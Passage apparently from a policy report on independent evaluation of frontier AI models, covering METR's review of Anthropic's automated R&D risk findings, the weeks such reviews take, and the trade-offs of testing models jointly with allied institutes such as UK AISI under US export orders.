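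Outsiders can examine a developer closely and still disagree with it, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows. METR, an independent research organisation, saw a private version of Anthropic's report and much other unpublished data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings.

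The drawback is the time this takes. METR's wider investigation of AI research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, more than half the 20-week lead in the example. The investigation also found that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before, so findings go out of date sooner than they used to. Officials would need a standing panel whose members already have clearances and access to the models, so that only the new comparison remains when a case comes up.

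Testing with allies would add both expertise and data. UK AISI can test models on simulated networks, which CAISI has not publicly shown it can do, and allied intelligence services may know things about an adversary's tools that American ones do not. Allies that agree with the result are also more likely to adopt the same control. However, joint testing would cause some delay and increase the risk of leaks, and the White House may object to sharing unreleased models, as it did in September. American export orders can also restrict joint testing. UK AISI's British staff are foreign persons, so the June order, as written, barred them from testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. Commerce could avoid this by exempting allied government testers in any future order.
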